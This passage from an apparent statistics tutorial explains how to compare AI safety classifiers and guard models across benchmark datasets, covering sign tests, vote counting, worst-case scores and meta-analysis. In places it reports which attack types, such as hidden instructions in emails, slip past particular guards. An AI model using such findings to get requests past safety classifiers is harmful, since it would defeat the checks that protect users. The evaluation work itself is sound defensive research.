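2. Suppose that neither classifier tends to do better, so that each dataset is a fair coin toss. The probability of 11 or more heads in 15 tosses is (1,365 + 455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 32,768, or 0.059.
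3. Double it, because 11 wins for the logistic regression would have been just as surprising. This gives a p-value of 0.12.

A split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about one time in eight even if neither classifier had an advantage. One more win, 12 to 3, would have given a p-value of 0.035. The share of wins is 73%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 89%, so the data are compatible with anything from an even split to a large majority.

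Five wins out of five give a p-value of 0.063 in a two-sided sign test, so a benchmark with five tasks can't reach the 5% level no matter how large the gains are.

The sign test can detect a difference that is small on average if nearly all the tasks change in the same direction. *When Benchmarks Lie* also tests removing a whole category of attack from training instead of a single dataset. This lowers overall accuracy by only a further 2.6 points, but a sign test on the 16 per-dataset differences gives a p-value below 0.001, which requires at least 15 of them to have the same sign. Accuracy on llmail rose by 9.9 points, so llmail must be the one exception.

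Dropping ties can hide a lot of data. In *The effect direction plot revisited*, Hilton Boon and Thomson (2020) applied the sign test to studies of whether warmer, more energy-efficient housing improves health. For general health, five studies pointed to an improvement, one pointed to a deterioration, and one was unclear. For respiratory health, the figures were five, one and four. Because the test drops the unclear studies, both outcomes have a p-value of 0.22, although the evidence on respiratory health is more mixed. The same can happen when two safety classifiers are compared on a benchmark that includes easy tasks on which both score 100%.

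Hilton Boon and Thomson also mention a dispute over whether the coin-toss model is appropriate for this kind of data. The model assumes independent results, but the 17 fitted classifiers share most of their training data, and some test datasets resemble each other. One peculiarity of the training data could therefore shift the results on several datasets in the same direction. The true p-value is then probably higher than 0.12.

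### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test partly accounts for the size of the differences. The analyst drops the ties, ranks the remaining differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the gains and the losses separately.

For the neural network, the smallest difference is the gain on dolly_15k, which gets rank 1. The gains on deepset and safeguard are equal, so they share ranks 2 and 3 and get 2.5 each. The four losses rank 8th (enron), 10th (BIPIA), 14th (yanismiraoui) and 15th (llmail), and their ranks add up to 47. The ranks of the 11 gains make up the remaining 73 of the total of 120.

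If the differences were symmetric around zero, each side would expect 60. With n differences, the standard deviation of either total is

√[n(n + 1)(2n + 1) / 24],

which is 17.6 for n = 15. The observed totals are 13 points from 60, or 0.74 standard deviations, and the normal approximation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.46.

This test gives weaker evidence for the neural network than the sign test does, because the two largest differences are both losses. It accounts for the size of a difference only through its rank, so the loss on llmail would have rank 15 whether it were 11 points or 70.

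Ranks also depend on the scale. Switching from points to log-odds moves the gain on dolly_15k from rank 1 to rank 12 and makes the gain on injecagent the largest difference. The losses' ranks then add up to only 32, and the signed-rank test's p-value falls from 0.46 to 0.11. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.12 on either scale, because a gain in points is always a gain in log-odds. This consistency is an advantage when there is no obvious reason to prefer one scale.

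The tests did not detect a general tendency in one direction, which is compatible with large differences in both directions. The differences on llmail and jayavibhav are far too large to be sampling noise, so neither p-value means that the two classifiers are equally good.

### Why meta-analysts reject counts of significant results

Reviewers of medical research used to sort studies by whether they found a significant benefit, a significant harm, or neither, and then take the largest group as the overall result. This is known as vote counting. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, now advises against it. Its handbook chapter on alternatives to meta-analysis, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), calls vote counting based on significance "unacceptable".

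A study can fail to reach significance just because it is small, so a small study may count as a failure even when it finds the same benefit as a large study that counts as a success.

When studies have low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a true effect, vote counting becomes more likely to miss the effect as studies accumulate. Viechtbauer (2016), in a talk on meta-analysis, attributes this point to a 1985 book by Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin.

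Suppose that a new classifier is truly better than an old one by five points on every task, 52.5% against 47.5%, and that each task has 400 prompts. The standard error of each difference is about 3.5 points, so a given task has only about a 30% chance of showing a significant gain. A reviewer who accepts the new classifier only if more than half the tasks show a significant gain will reach the right answer with these probabilities:

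| Tasks | Chance of accepting the better classifier |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 16% |
| 15 | 5% |
| 51 | 0.1% |

As the number of tasks grows, the share with significant gains gets closer to 30%. Because that is less than half, the reviewer becomes almost certain to reject a classifier that is better on every task. The average gain avoids this problem, since its standard error over 51 tasks is about half a point, a tenth of the true gain.

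Counting tasks by the direction of the difference, significant or not, also works in this example. Each task has about a 92% chance of showing a positive difference, so with 15 tasks the sign test would reach the 5% level about 97% of the time. If there is no true difference, about half the observed differences will be positive, regardless of test set size. A true gain on every task raises that share above half, and the increase is easier to detect with more tasks.

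This is why McKenzie and Brennan reject counts by significance but accept counts by direction, which they illustrate with invented data on whether women are more satisfied with midwife-led care. Of the 12 trials that report a direction, 10 favour midwife-led care, which gives a p-value of 0.039 and a 95% interval of 55% to 95% for the share of favourable trials.

McKenzie and Brennan recommend vote counting mainly when studies report too little for a proper meta-analysis, and they want reviewers to present any available effect sizes beside the count. Evaluations of safety classifiers nearly always report a score for each task, so there is little excuse for giving a count alone. McKenzie and Brennan also warn that phrases such as "3 of 10 studies showed improvement" are vote counts too, often given without the counting rule. The same is true of "improves on 9 of 12 benchmarks", which could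 refer to any positive difference or only to significant ones.

Low statistical power is less of a problem for classifiers than for medical trials, because many test sets contain thousands of prompts. However, large test sets can make very small gains statistically significant. A 0.2-point gain on dolly_15k is significant, but an operator might not care about it.

### Estimating how many datasets show a real gain

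Testing each dataset separately for significance can also overcount wins. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, consider 100 independent datasets on which two algorithms perform equally well. At the 5% level, about five datasets will show a significant gain by chance, and the probability of at least one is 99.4%.

Analysts can count the improved datasets with a statistical guarantee by using a method that Benjamini and Heller developed in 2008. Let N be the number of datasets and k the unknown number on which the new algorithm is truly better. For each u from 1 to N, the analyst tests the hypothesis that k is smaller than u, known as the partial conjunction hypothesis. Rejecting it for u = 3, for instance, is evidence of a real gain on at least three datasets. The estimate of k is the largest u for which the analyst rejects this hypothesis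 and those for all smaller u. If each test uses the 5% level, the chance of overstating k is at most 5%.

The calculation starts from one p-value for each dataset, sorted from smallest to largest as p₍₁₎ to p₍N₎. There are two versions:

Bonferroni: p(u) = (N − u + 1) × p₍u₎

Fisher: p(u) = probability that a chi-squared variable with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom is at least −2 × [ln p₍u₎ + … + ln p₍N₎]

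The Bonferroni version starts from the fact that if there are fewer than u real gains, at least N − u + 1 datasets have none. At most u − 1 datasets remain, so the u smallest p-values must include at least one from a dataset without a gain. The chance that any of N − u + 1 such p-values falls below a small number c is at most (N − u + 1) × c, even if the datasets are related. Fisher's version combines the p-values from the u-th smallest upwards, so it can add up several results that are each slightly too weak, but it requires independent datasets.

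Dror and colleagues apply both to Mate and Redshift, two programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Mate scored higher on all seven kinds of text, by between 0.4 and 1.0 points. The p-values were 0.0046 for magazines, 0.0376 for newswire, and between 0.08 and 0.17 for the other five. The formulas then give these results, where each Bonferroni figure is the highest reached so far because the analyst has to reject every smaller u first:

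| u | u-th smallest p-value | Bonferroni | Fisher |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0046 | 0.032 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.0376 | 0.23 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.0823 | 0.41 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.0912 | 0.41 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.0969 | 0.41 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 0.0979 | 0.41 | 0.083 |
| 7 | 0.1662 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

An ordinary count of significant results gives two datasets, the Bonferroni version gives one, and Fisher's gives five. Fisher's count is higher because several p-values a little under 0.10 are unlikely to occur together by chance. However, it is rather sensitive to the significance level, falling from five to two at the 1% level.

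Fisher's version does not identify the five datasets. To identify them, Dror and colleagues recommend the Holm procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/N, the next with 0.05/(N − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This procedure identifies only the magazines dataset.

They also simulated 100 datasets with no real gains, first with independent datasets and then with correlations within two groups of 33. The table gives the share of simulations in which each method wrongly detected at least one gain.

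| Method | Independent datasets | Partly correlated datasets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counting significant results | 96.3% | 94.3% |
| Bonferroni | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| Fisher | 2.1% | 23.4% |

Bonferroni is therefore the safer choice for safety benchmarks, which often borrow prompts and attack templates from one another.

Both versions need p-values that all test for a gain in the same direction, which is easy to get wrong. In another application, Dror and colleagues list six languages in which a word-tagging model called MIMICK beats its rival, but the accuracies in the same paper show that MIMICK is worse in three of them (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). The p-values evidently came from tests of whether the models differed, not whether MIMICK was better.

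The Bonferroni version, applied to the 17 safety datasets with one-sided p-values from the standard errors above, gives at least six datasets where the neural network is truly better and, with the direction reversed, at least four where the logistic regression is. Both counts only just pass, with p-values of about 0.048 and 0.042, and rounding in the published accuracies could change either. Still, there is good evidence that each model is truly better on some datasets, so noise alone does not explain the neural network's 4 losses against its 11 wins.

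### How thresholds and the mix of datasets can decide the count

If a classifier's threshold is lowered, it flags everything it did before and usually more. Its accuracy therefore cannot fall on a dataset of only malicious prompts, and cannot rise on one of only harmless prompts. On a mixed dataset, accuracy rises if more than half the newly flagged prompts are malicious.

Lowering the threshold enough to change at least one decision on each single-class dataset would improve results on the six all-malicious datasets and worsen them on the five all-harmless ones, leaving aside the mixed datasets. With two all-malicious datasets and ten all-harmless ones, the same change would improve two results and worsen ten. In both cases, the classifier would be no better or worse at telling malicious prompts from harmless ones.

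*When Benchmarks Lie* reports results for the logistic regression at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.5 it catches more attacks in all six attack categories, for example 66.7% instead of 53.1% of instructions hidden in documents, but it also flags 6.8% of harmless prompts instead of 3.7%. If harmless prompts count as a seventh category, lowering the threshold improves six categories and worsens one, even though the classifier is the same.

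The threshold can also reverse a comparison between different classifiers. PromptGuard 2, a small attack detector from Meta, flags only 0.4% of the harmless prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, the logistic regression catches more attacks than PromptGuard 2 in three of four categories (harmful requests, jailbreaks and hidden instructions) and fewer in password extraction. When Fomin raised the logistic regression's threshold until it also flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts, it led only on harmful requests.

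The prompt-injection detector Deepset v2 is an extreme case. It catches at least 96.6% of the attacks in each of four categories and beats the logistic regression in four of five categories, but it would be useless in practice because it also flags 82.4% of harmless prompts.

The mix of datasets can just as easily favour a classifier that flags fewer prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* also tests Latent Prototype Moderation, which compares a prompt's activations with the average activations of malicious and harmless prompts and chooses the nearer. It beats the logistic regression on 9 of the 17 datasets, but its macro average is 3.8 points lower. Its wins include all five harmless datasets but only four of the other 12, and it misses far more of the attacks in BIPIA and llmail.

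The simplest remedy is to set every classifier to the same false positive rate and count wins in recall. If the published scores don't allow that, counting wins separately on malicious and harmless datasets can at least reveal a pure threshold effect. The neural network leads the logistic regression 4 to 2 on the malicious datasets, 3 to 1 on the harmless ones and 4 to 1 on the mixed ones, so a lower or higher threshold alone cannot explain its 11 wins.

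### Win rates on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest comparisons of probes. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, which might help a probe learn the right rule from few or noisy examples. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 two-way classification tasks. Some concern toxic or hateful text, but most are unrelated to safety, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page.

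They compared probes on these features with ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, using AUROC. When both probes used only the last token (a word or part of a word) of the text, the sparse-autoencoder probe won on 2.2% of datasets. When it instead used the highest value of each feature anywhere in the text, its win rate against the last-token baseline rose to 19.6%. The baseline was still limited to the last token, and after they added an ordinary probe that could also use every token, the win rate fell to 8.7%.

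These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so the apparent breakthrough may have amounted to eight extra wins, five of which disappeared with a fairer baseline. A win rate depends on the baseline used for comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that an earlier report in favour of sparse autoencoders relied on a single dataset that may have been one of the few on which the autoencoders win.

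The averages are consistent with the low win rates. In their main experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated choosing the best kind of probe for each task using validation data, which is set aside for making such choices. When they added sparse-autoencoder probes to the options, this procedure chose them on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the mean AUROC on the test data fell slightly. A probe can do best on validation data by luck, so the number of times a method is chosen does not show how many tasks it improved. When training data was scarce or one class was rare, the procedure chose sparse-autoencoder probes on up to 40 datasets, with no average gain. A direct comparison using deliberately mislabelled training examples also found no average gain.

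*When Benchmarks Lie* presents its sparse-autoencoder results as confirmation. The averages support this, since the sparse-autoencoder probe's macro average is 4.2 points below that of logistic regression on raw activations, but the sparse-autoencoder probe wins on 9 of the 17 datasets. Four of those wins are on harmless datasets, and only two are on the six malicious ones. At a threshold of 0.5, a probe that flags fewer harmless prompts gains accuracy on harmless datasets even if it also misses more attacks. Kantamneni's comparison avoided this problem by using AUROC.

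## The worst case across tasks

A count of wins ignores the size of each loss. A worst-case measure goes to the other extreme and ignores everything except the single worst result. Two different measures go by that name. Let s_i be the new classifier's score on held-out task i and d_i the per-task difference from the baseline, as before. Then

lowest score = the smallest s_i

largest loss = the most negative d_i

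The worst case across tasks can be a classifier's lowest score or its largest loss relative to a baseline. The lowest score depends only on that classifier, but the largest loss measures the effect of replacing the baseline, so it depends as much on the baseline's scores as on the new classifier's.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the lowest accuracy and the largest loss occur on different datasets and lead to different choices of classifier. Both classifiers have their lowest accuracy on HarmBench, where the neural network scores 44.8% and the logistic regression 42.8%. But the neural network's largest loss, 25.6 points on llmail, is greater than the logistic regression's, so the logistic regression is the safer choice by that measure.

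Which dataset is worst can also depend on the setup. The logistic regression reads the language model's activations at the last token of the user's message. When Fomin read them at the last token before the model's reply, accuracy rose from 43% to 65% on HarmBench but fell from 71% to 29% on llmail. Changing the underlying language model can have an even larger effect. The same kind of classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in injecagent when it read activations from Llama-3.1-8B, but none when it read them from the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B.

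### Attackers can choose the task

An average over tasks describes protection against a fixed mix of requests, but people who want to misuse a system don't have to keep to that mix. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of one kind of harmful request and 1% of another, for an average of 50%. Anyone who discovers the weakness will send only the second kind, and 99% of those requests will get through.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give the formal version. Let L_g be a model's expected loss on group g (its error rate, for example) and q_g the share of inputs that come from that group. The overall loss is

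q_1 L_1 + q_2 L_2 + … + q_m L_m.

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the largest L_g, and it reaches that value when every input comes from the worst group. If an attacker can choose the shares, the classifier should therefore be judged by its lowest group score.

How far this applies to safety classifiers depends on whether attackers can move between tasks. They often can when the tasks are different wordings of the same request. But someone who hides instructions in emails for an AI agent to read usually has no access to the user's prompts, and someone who wants help with fraud gains nothing if the classifier misses an unrelated harm.

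An attacker free to use any of the 17 datasets would choose requests like HarmBench's, and would get 57.2% of them past the logistic regression and 55.2% past the neural network. The neural network's worse result on llmail would not matter in that case. An attacker limited to email, however, would get 28.6% past the logistic regression and 54.2% past the neural network.

The argument for using the worst case doesn't apply to harmless datasets, because nobody picks out the ordinary business emails most likely to cause false alarms. It makes sense to take the minimum over malicious datasets only, and to average false alarms over harmless datasets, weighted by expected traffic.

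### Group DRO and WILDS

Sagawa and colleagues trained models with group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst group in the training data instead of the average loss. In one experiment they pasted photographs of water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land, and the background usually matched the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a water bird on land. A model with ordinary training classified 97.3% of the test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Group DRO, with training stopped early to keep the network from memorising the images, reached 86.0% on the worst combination and 93.2% on average.

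A year later, *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) included worst-group scores in a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic changes between training and test data. One dataset tests something close to what a modern guard model does, which is to label online comments as toxic or not. Each group consists of either the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention one of eight demographic identities, and the score is the model's lowest accuracy on any group. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 92.2% and worst-group accuracy was 56.0%. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%, but it scored below ordinary training on the other nine datasets.

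In WILDS, Koh and colleagues used worst-case scores mainly where the groups were known and already present in training, such as the identities in the comments or the regions of the world in satellite images. They mostly used averages for shifts to new domains, such as a new hospital. Held-out tasks for safety classifiers are more like these new domains than like known groups.

Papers still report a worst-group score beside the average. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 71.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 61.3% for its method on income data. HazardAuditor's minimum F1 applies the same idea to safety classifiers. The precautions that accompanied earlier worst-group scores are now less common. Koh and colleagues fixed their groups beforehand, tripled the size of the original test set for comments,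 merged small identities into larger ones, and dropped one that had too little data. Every remaining identity had at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic test comments. By contrast, HarmBench, on which both classifiers in *When Benchmarks Lie* score lowest, has 400 prompts.

### Bad labels, hard tasks and longer benchmarks

One common objection to the minimum is that a single bad dataset can decide it. If a fraction e of a dataset's labels are wrong at random, a classifier whose true accuracy is a will appear to have an accuracy of

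e + (1 − 2e) × a.

Random label errors can make a score misleadingly low, but they make the largest loss look smaller. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 80%. The same errors multiply the difference between two classifiers by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of wrong labels, so a true 10-point loss looks like a 6-point one. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can make a better classifier appear to lose. This happens, for example, when the baseline helped to label the data and its mistakes count as correct answers.

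Label errors also interfere with training on the worst group. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that when one group has very noisy labels, Group DRO either overfits to the noise or fails to equalise the losses.

The best defence of reporting the minimum is that it shows which dataset to check. Someone can read a sample of the errors on that dataset in an afternoon, then report the minimum with and without it. Across the 17 datasets, removing HarmBench raises the logistic regression's lowest accuracy from 42.8% to 55.8%, but the neural network's only from 44.8% to 45.6%. The neural network's 2-point lead becomes a 10-point deficit, even though there is no sign that anything is wrong with HarmBench.

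Irrelevant datasets are easier to deal with. The operator of a chatbot that never reads email can leave out llmail. The operator should decide this before seeing the results, because after a bad result almost any dataset can start to look irrelevant.

A low score may also mean that the task is hard for any model. Koh and colleagues tested this with satellite images that a model had to classify by building type or land use. A model trained on images from before 2013 was right on only 32.3% of later images from Africa, the worst region. Yet it scored 69.1% on older African images, one of its best results. When they added recent images but kept the training set the same size, accuracy in the worst region rose to 48.6%. At least 16 points of the shortfall therefore came from the change over time rather than the difficulty of the task. The equivalent test for a guard is to train it on part of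 the held-out dataset and see how much it improves on the rest.

The other standard objection is that the minimum can only fall or stay the same as tasks are added. A developer who tests on 30 datasets will usually report a worse minimum than one who tests on five, which rewards narrow testing. Comparing classifiers only on the same tasks removes this unfairness. Part of the fall is noise, but the rest is informative, since each new task may reveal a weakness that attackers could already have used.

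### How noise lowers the minimum

Suppose a new classifier has the same true difference from its baseline on all 17 tasks, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. Some estimates will be too high and some too low, and the minimum picks out the one that is furthest too low. For 17 independent, normally distributed estimates, it is on average 1.79 standard errors below the truth, or about 5.4 points. More tasks make it worse:

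| Tasks | Expected minimum, relative to the truth (points) |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | −1.7 |
| 5 | −3.5 |
| 17 | −5.4 |
| 50 | −6.7 |
| 100 | −7.5 |

A classifier that is truly two points better on all 17 tasks would, on average, appear 3.4 points worse on its worst task. It would have a 99% chance of appearing worse on at least one task.

Datasets with a few hundred prompts, such as HarmBench and deepset, typically have standard errors of about 3 points, while most of the large datasets have standard errors well under one point. When sizes vary this much, noise tends to put the small datasets at the bottom of the ranking. Noise can't explain the loss on llmail, which is about 38 times its standard error of 0.67.

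Training also adds noise. Across five training runs of the comment classifier in WILDS, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for worst-group accuracy. A single run would have been enough to measure the average, but its worst-group accuracy could easily have been off by several points.

### Steadier measures

A **lower confidence bound** allows for sampling noise. To be 95% sure that no task's true difference is below its bound, an analyst with 17 tasks can subtract 2.75 standard errors from each estimate. This is the Bonferroni correction again, with an error rate of 0.05/17 for each task. The neural network's bound on llmail is −27.5 points, hardly different from the estimate. On HarmBench, where it gained 2.0 points, the bound is −7.7, so 400 prompts are too few to rule out a sizeable loss. By design, the method generally subtracts more from the estimates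 for small datasets. Sagawa and colleagues used a similar idea in training. They added a penalty proportional to 1/√n to the loss for each group of size n, because models generalize less reliably from small groups.

A **correction for selection** tries to remove the bias. Adding 5.4 points to the minimum is right in the example above only because all the tasks had the same true difference. If one task is far worse than the others, it will have the lowest estimate nearly every time, so there is almost no selection bias to correct. An analyst who doesn't know which situation applies can split the data, using half of each dataset's prompts to find the worst task and the other half to estimate the difference on it. This estimate has no selection bias, but its standard error is about 40% larger than with all the prompts, and noise in the first half may lead the analyst to pick the wrong task.

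A **low quantile** can be reported instead of the very worst result. For a dataset of product reviews, Koh and colleagues reported the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, which was 53.8% against an average of 71.9%. Its standard deviation between training runs was 0.8 points, much less than for the worst group in the comments. A quantile also stabilises as tasks are added, while the minimum can keep falling. But it doesn't measure how bad the results below it are. With 100 tasks, a guard could miss every attack on nine of them without affecting its 10th percentile. With 17, the 10th percentile is close to the second or third lowest score, and its exact value depends on how the software interpolates.

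The **mean of the worst fifth** does take those results into account. It comes from finance, where the average of the lowest fraction p of outcomes, here one fifth, is called tail value at risk or conditional value at risk. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) use it to compare the quality of language models' answers in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*. They warn that the mean win rate, a popular way to rank models by how often they beat others, ignores how badly a model fails. In their tests, Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate but close to last in their other rankings.

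The worst fifth of the 17 datasets is about three datasets. The three lowest accuracies average 53.9% for the logistic regression (HarmBench, yanismiraoui and BIPIA) and 45.4% for the neural network (HarmBench, yanismiraoui and llmail). The neural network's single lowest score is two points higher than the logistic regression's, so using three datasets instead of one reverses the ranking. The three-dataset average is probably the better summary, because the neural network scores below 46% on three kinds of attack and the logistic regression on only one.

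Averaging the worst three estimates reduces the selection bias but does not remove it. In the example with equal true differences, their mean is still about 4.1 points too low, compared with 5.4 for the minimum. The mean also does not show how the classifier performs on the single worst task, which an attacker may find. An operator concerned about this also needs the lowest score, with the dataset's name and size.

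### Nineteen guards in GuardSet-X

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on the more than 100,000 examples in *GuardSet-X*, a benchmark first named Poly-Guard. They extracted over 1,000 safety rules from more than 150 policy documents and sorted them into over 400 risk categories. For each rule, they had language models write texts that broke it, then made small changes to produce similar but harmless texts. The guards were already-trained products from various companies, so this was a test on new material rather than a leave-one-out experiment.

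Kang and colleagues summarise the results in 12 columns covering eight domains, such as finance, education and social media. The table shows the mean and lowest F1 scores across those columns for six guards, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row shows the scores calculated for an imaginary guard that flags everything.

| Guard | Mean F1 | Lowest F1 | Where |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| LlamaGuard 2 | 57.8 | 44.7 | education |
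| LlamaGuard 3 (1B) | 48.3 | 46.0 | education |
| LlamaGuard 3 (8B) | 44.1 | 13.8 | code |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 45.9 | 5.3 | EU AI Act |
| WildGuard | 72.1 | 55.0 | code |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 76.5 | 63.8 | code |
| Flags everything | 66.7 | 66.7 | all equal |

LlamaGuard 4 improves on the larger LlamaGuard 3 in 10 of the 12 columns and by 1.8 points on average, but its F1 is 31.7 points lower on risks from the EU AI Act and 26.7 points lower on risks from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An operator who looked only at the average and the number of columns improved would upgrade, which would be a serious mistake if their main concern is compliance with European law.

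The minimum can mislead just as badly in the other direction, by favouring a guard that is about equally poor everywhere. It ranks the small LlamaGuard 3 above LlamaGuard 2, 46.0 to 44.7, although LlamaGuard 2 is better in 10 of the 12 columns and has a mean 9.5 points higher. The small guard has no especially weak column, but it catches between 44% and 53% of the unsafe texts in each, and its F1 is always close to 50, roughly what tossing a coin would achieve when half the texts are unsafe. Averaging the two worst columns doesn't separate the guards either, because both get 46.25.

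If half the texts in each column are unsafe, as the paired design implies, the imaginary guard that flags everything would have an F1 of 66.7 in every column, which is higher than the minimum of any of the 19 real guards. A worst-case F1 should therefore be reported with a limit on false alarms, or the guards should be compared at a fixed false positive rate.

Some problems show up only when the columns are split into finer categories. Across the categories in Instagram's policies, LlamaGuard's average F1 rose from 29.4 in its first version to 60.5 in its fourth, but its F1 on hate speech fell from 77.7 in the third version to 73.4 in the fourth. Kang and colleagues conclude that newer guards cover more kinds of risk but may get worse at common ones.

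### Public prompts and new ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared just two groups of prompts. One had 1,300 prompts from public datasets, and the other had 145 that were written for the study, so no guard could have trained on them. Young tested ten guards and reported the accuracy on each group for nine. Five of them are in this table, with two imaginary guards added for comparison:

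| Guard | All prompts (%) | Public (%) | New (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3 | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0 | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.9 | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5 | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 48.4 | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 |
| Flags nothing | 35.3 | 38.5 | 6.9 | 31.6 |
| Flags everything | 64.7 | 61.5 | 93.1 | −31.6 |

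A different model comes first on each summary. Qwen3Guard-8B is the most accurate overall. LlamaGuard-3-1B has the highest accuracy on the new prompts, which is the lower of its two group scores, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has the smallest drop. Young argues that generalization should be the main measure and suggests that the last two models may suit operators who expect new attacks.

That advice is hard to accept, because the guard with the smallest drop lets through half of the harmful prompts and flags a third of the harmless ones. Random guessing would show no drop either. LlamaGuard-3-1B's lead on the new prompts is also uncertain, because the margin of error on 145 prompts is about 8 points either way.

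The two groups also have different shares of harmless prompts, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that rarely flags anything is right about most harmless prompts, which raises its score considerably in the public group but very little in the new group, as the row for flagging nothing shows. This explains LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop. The published totals imply that it caught 21% or 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its ability to catch them may not have changed.

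Qwen3Guard-8B's drop remains under the same check. The totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29% to 36% of the new ones. Young suggests that it may have overfitted to public benchmarks or even trained on their prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove this. The new prompts may simply be harder, since they were designed to get past guards.

Some of the labels are debatable too. One set of ten prompts covers borderline cases, and Young's examples include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. Nearly all the guards' errors on this set came from allowing prompts that Young had labelled as harmful. Agreement between annotators on the new prompts was high, but many operators would still want their chatbot to answer the question about chemicals.

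A guard's lowest accuracy across the nine kinds of new prompt would be of little use to an operator, because it is zero for most guards, whether their overall accuracy is 85% or 38%. On the hardest kind, which has 28 prompts, the best guard was right 25% of the time, and all the others combined were right only once or twice.

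## Spread across tasks, and what to expect on a new one

The worst result on a benchmark covers only the tested tasks. Meta-analysis has a standard model for predicting results on a new task, and this model also works for per-task differences.

### The random-effects model

For each held-out task i, the model splits the observed difference into three parts:

d_i = μ + u_i + e_i

Here μ is the average true difference over all tasks of this kind, u_i is the deviation of task i's true difference from that average, and e_i is sampling noise. Analysts usually assume that u_i and e_i are normally distributed, u_i with standard deviation τ and e_i with sampling variance v_i.

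The model treats the tasks' deviations as if they were random, although llmail's true difference was not drawn at random. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, that the model does this because nobody knows what causes the deviations. If τ is zero, all tasks share a single true difference, which is the assumption behind inverse-variance weighting.

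### Q, τ and I²

The statistic Q tests whether sampling noise alone could explain the variation. It compares each difference with the inverse-variance weighted average M_w:

Q = Σ (d_i − M_w)² / v_i

With k tasks and no real variation, Q averages k − 1. For the neural network and the logistic regression on the 17 datasets, that would be 16, but the actual value is about 1,760. More than four fifths of this comes from llmail.

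A large Q shows that the true differences vary, but not by how much, because Q also grows with the number of prompts. The heterogeneity τ measures the size of this variation in percentage points. A simple estimate subtracts the average sampling variance from the variance of the observed differences and takes the square root. Here, 54.7 − 1.8 = 52.9, so τ is about 7.3 points. The standard deviation of the observed differences is 7.4 points, so sampling noise adds almost nothing to the spread.

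The choice of estimator matters more. The DerSimonian–Laird method, for many years the only one in Cochrane's software, calculates τ from Q and gives 3.6 points for the same data. The two estimates would agree if the datasets had similar sampling variances, but dolly_15k's is so small that this dataset dominates M_w. Deeks and colleagues note that other estimators perform better in simulations, and that the choice can change the estimated heterogeneity a lot but seldom changes the average. Here the average is −0.9 with either estimator.

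I² is the percentage of the variation in observed differences that comes from real differences between tasks:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q, or zero if that is negative

It is roughly τ² / (τ² + s²), where s² is a typical sampling variance. For the 17 datasets it is 99%. A common rough guide for medical trials, which Deeks and colleagues reproduce with warnings, calls anything above 75% "considerable heterogeneity", but that guide is of little use for classifiers. Suppose that both classifiers are right about 80% of the time and that every task has the same number of prompts:

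| Prompts per task | I² if τ is 0.5 points | I² if τ is 7 points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 | 3% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 44% | 99.4% |
| 100,000 | 89% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 99.99% |

As test sets grow, s² shrinks towards zero, so I² approaches 100% however small τ is. An I² of 99% could therefore describe two classifiers whose difference hardly varies across tasks, or two whose difference varies by 14 points in either direction. An evaluation should report τ, because adding prompts makes its estimate more precise without systematically increasing it.

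### The average and the next task

The random-effects model leads to two intervals that are easy to confuse. Let M be the estimated average difference, SE(M) its standard error, and t the 97.5th percentile of the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Then

95% confidence interval for the average = M ± t × SE(M)

95% prediction interval for a new task = M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²)

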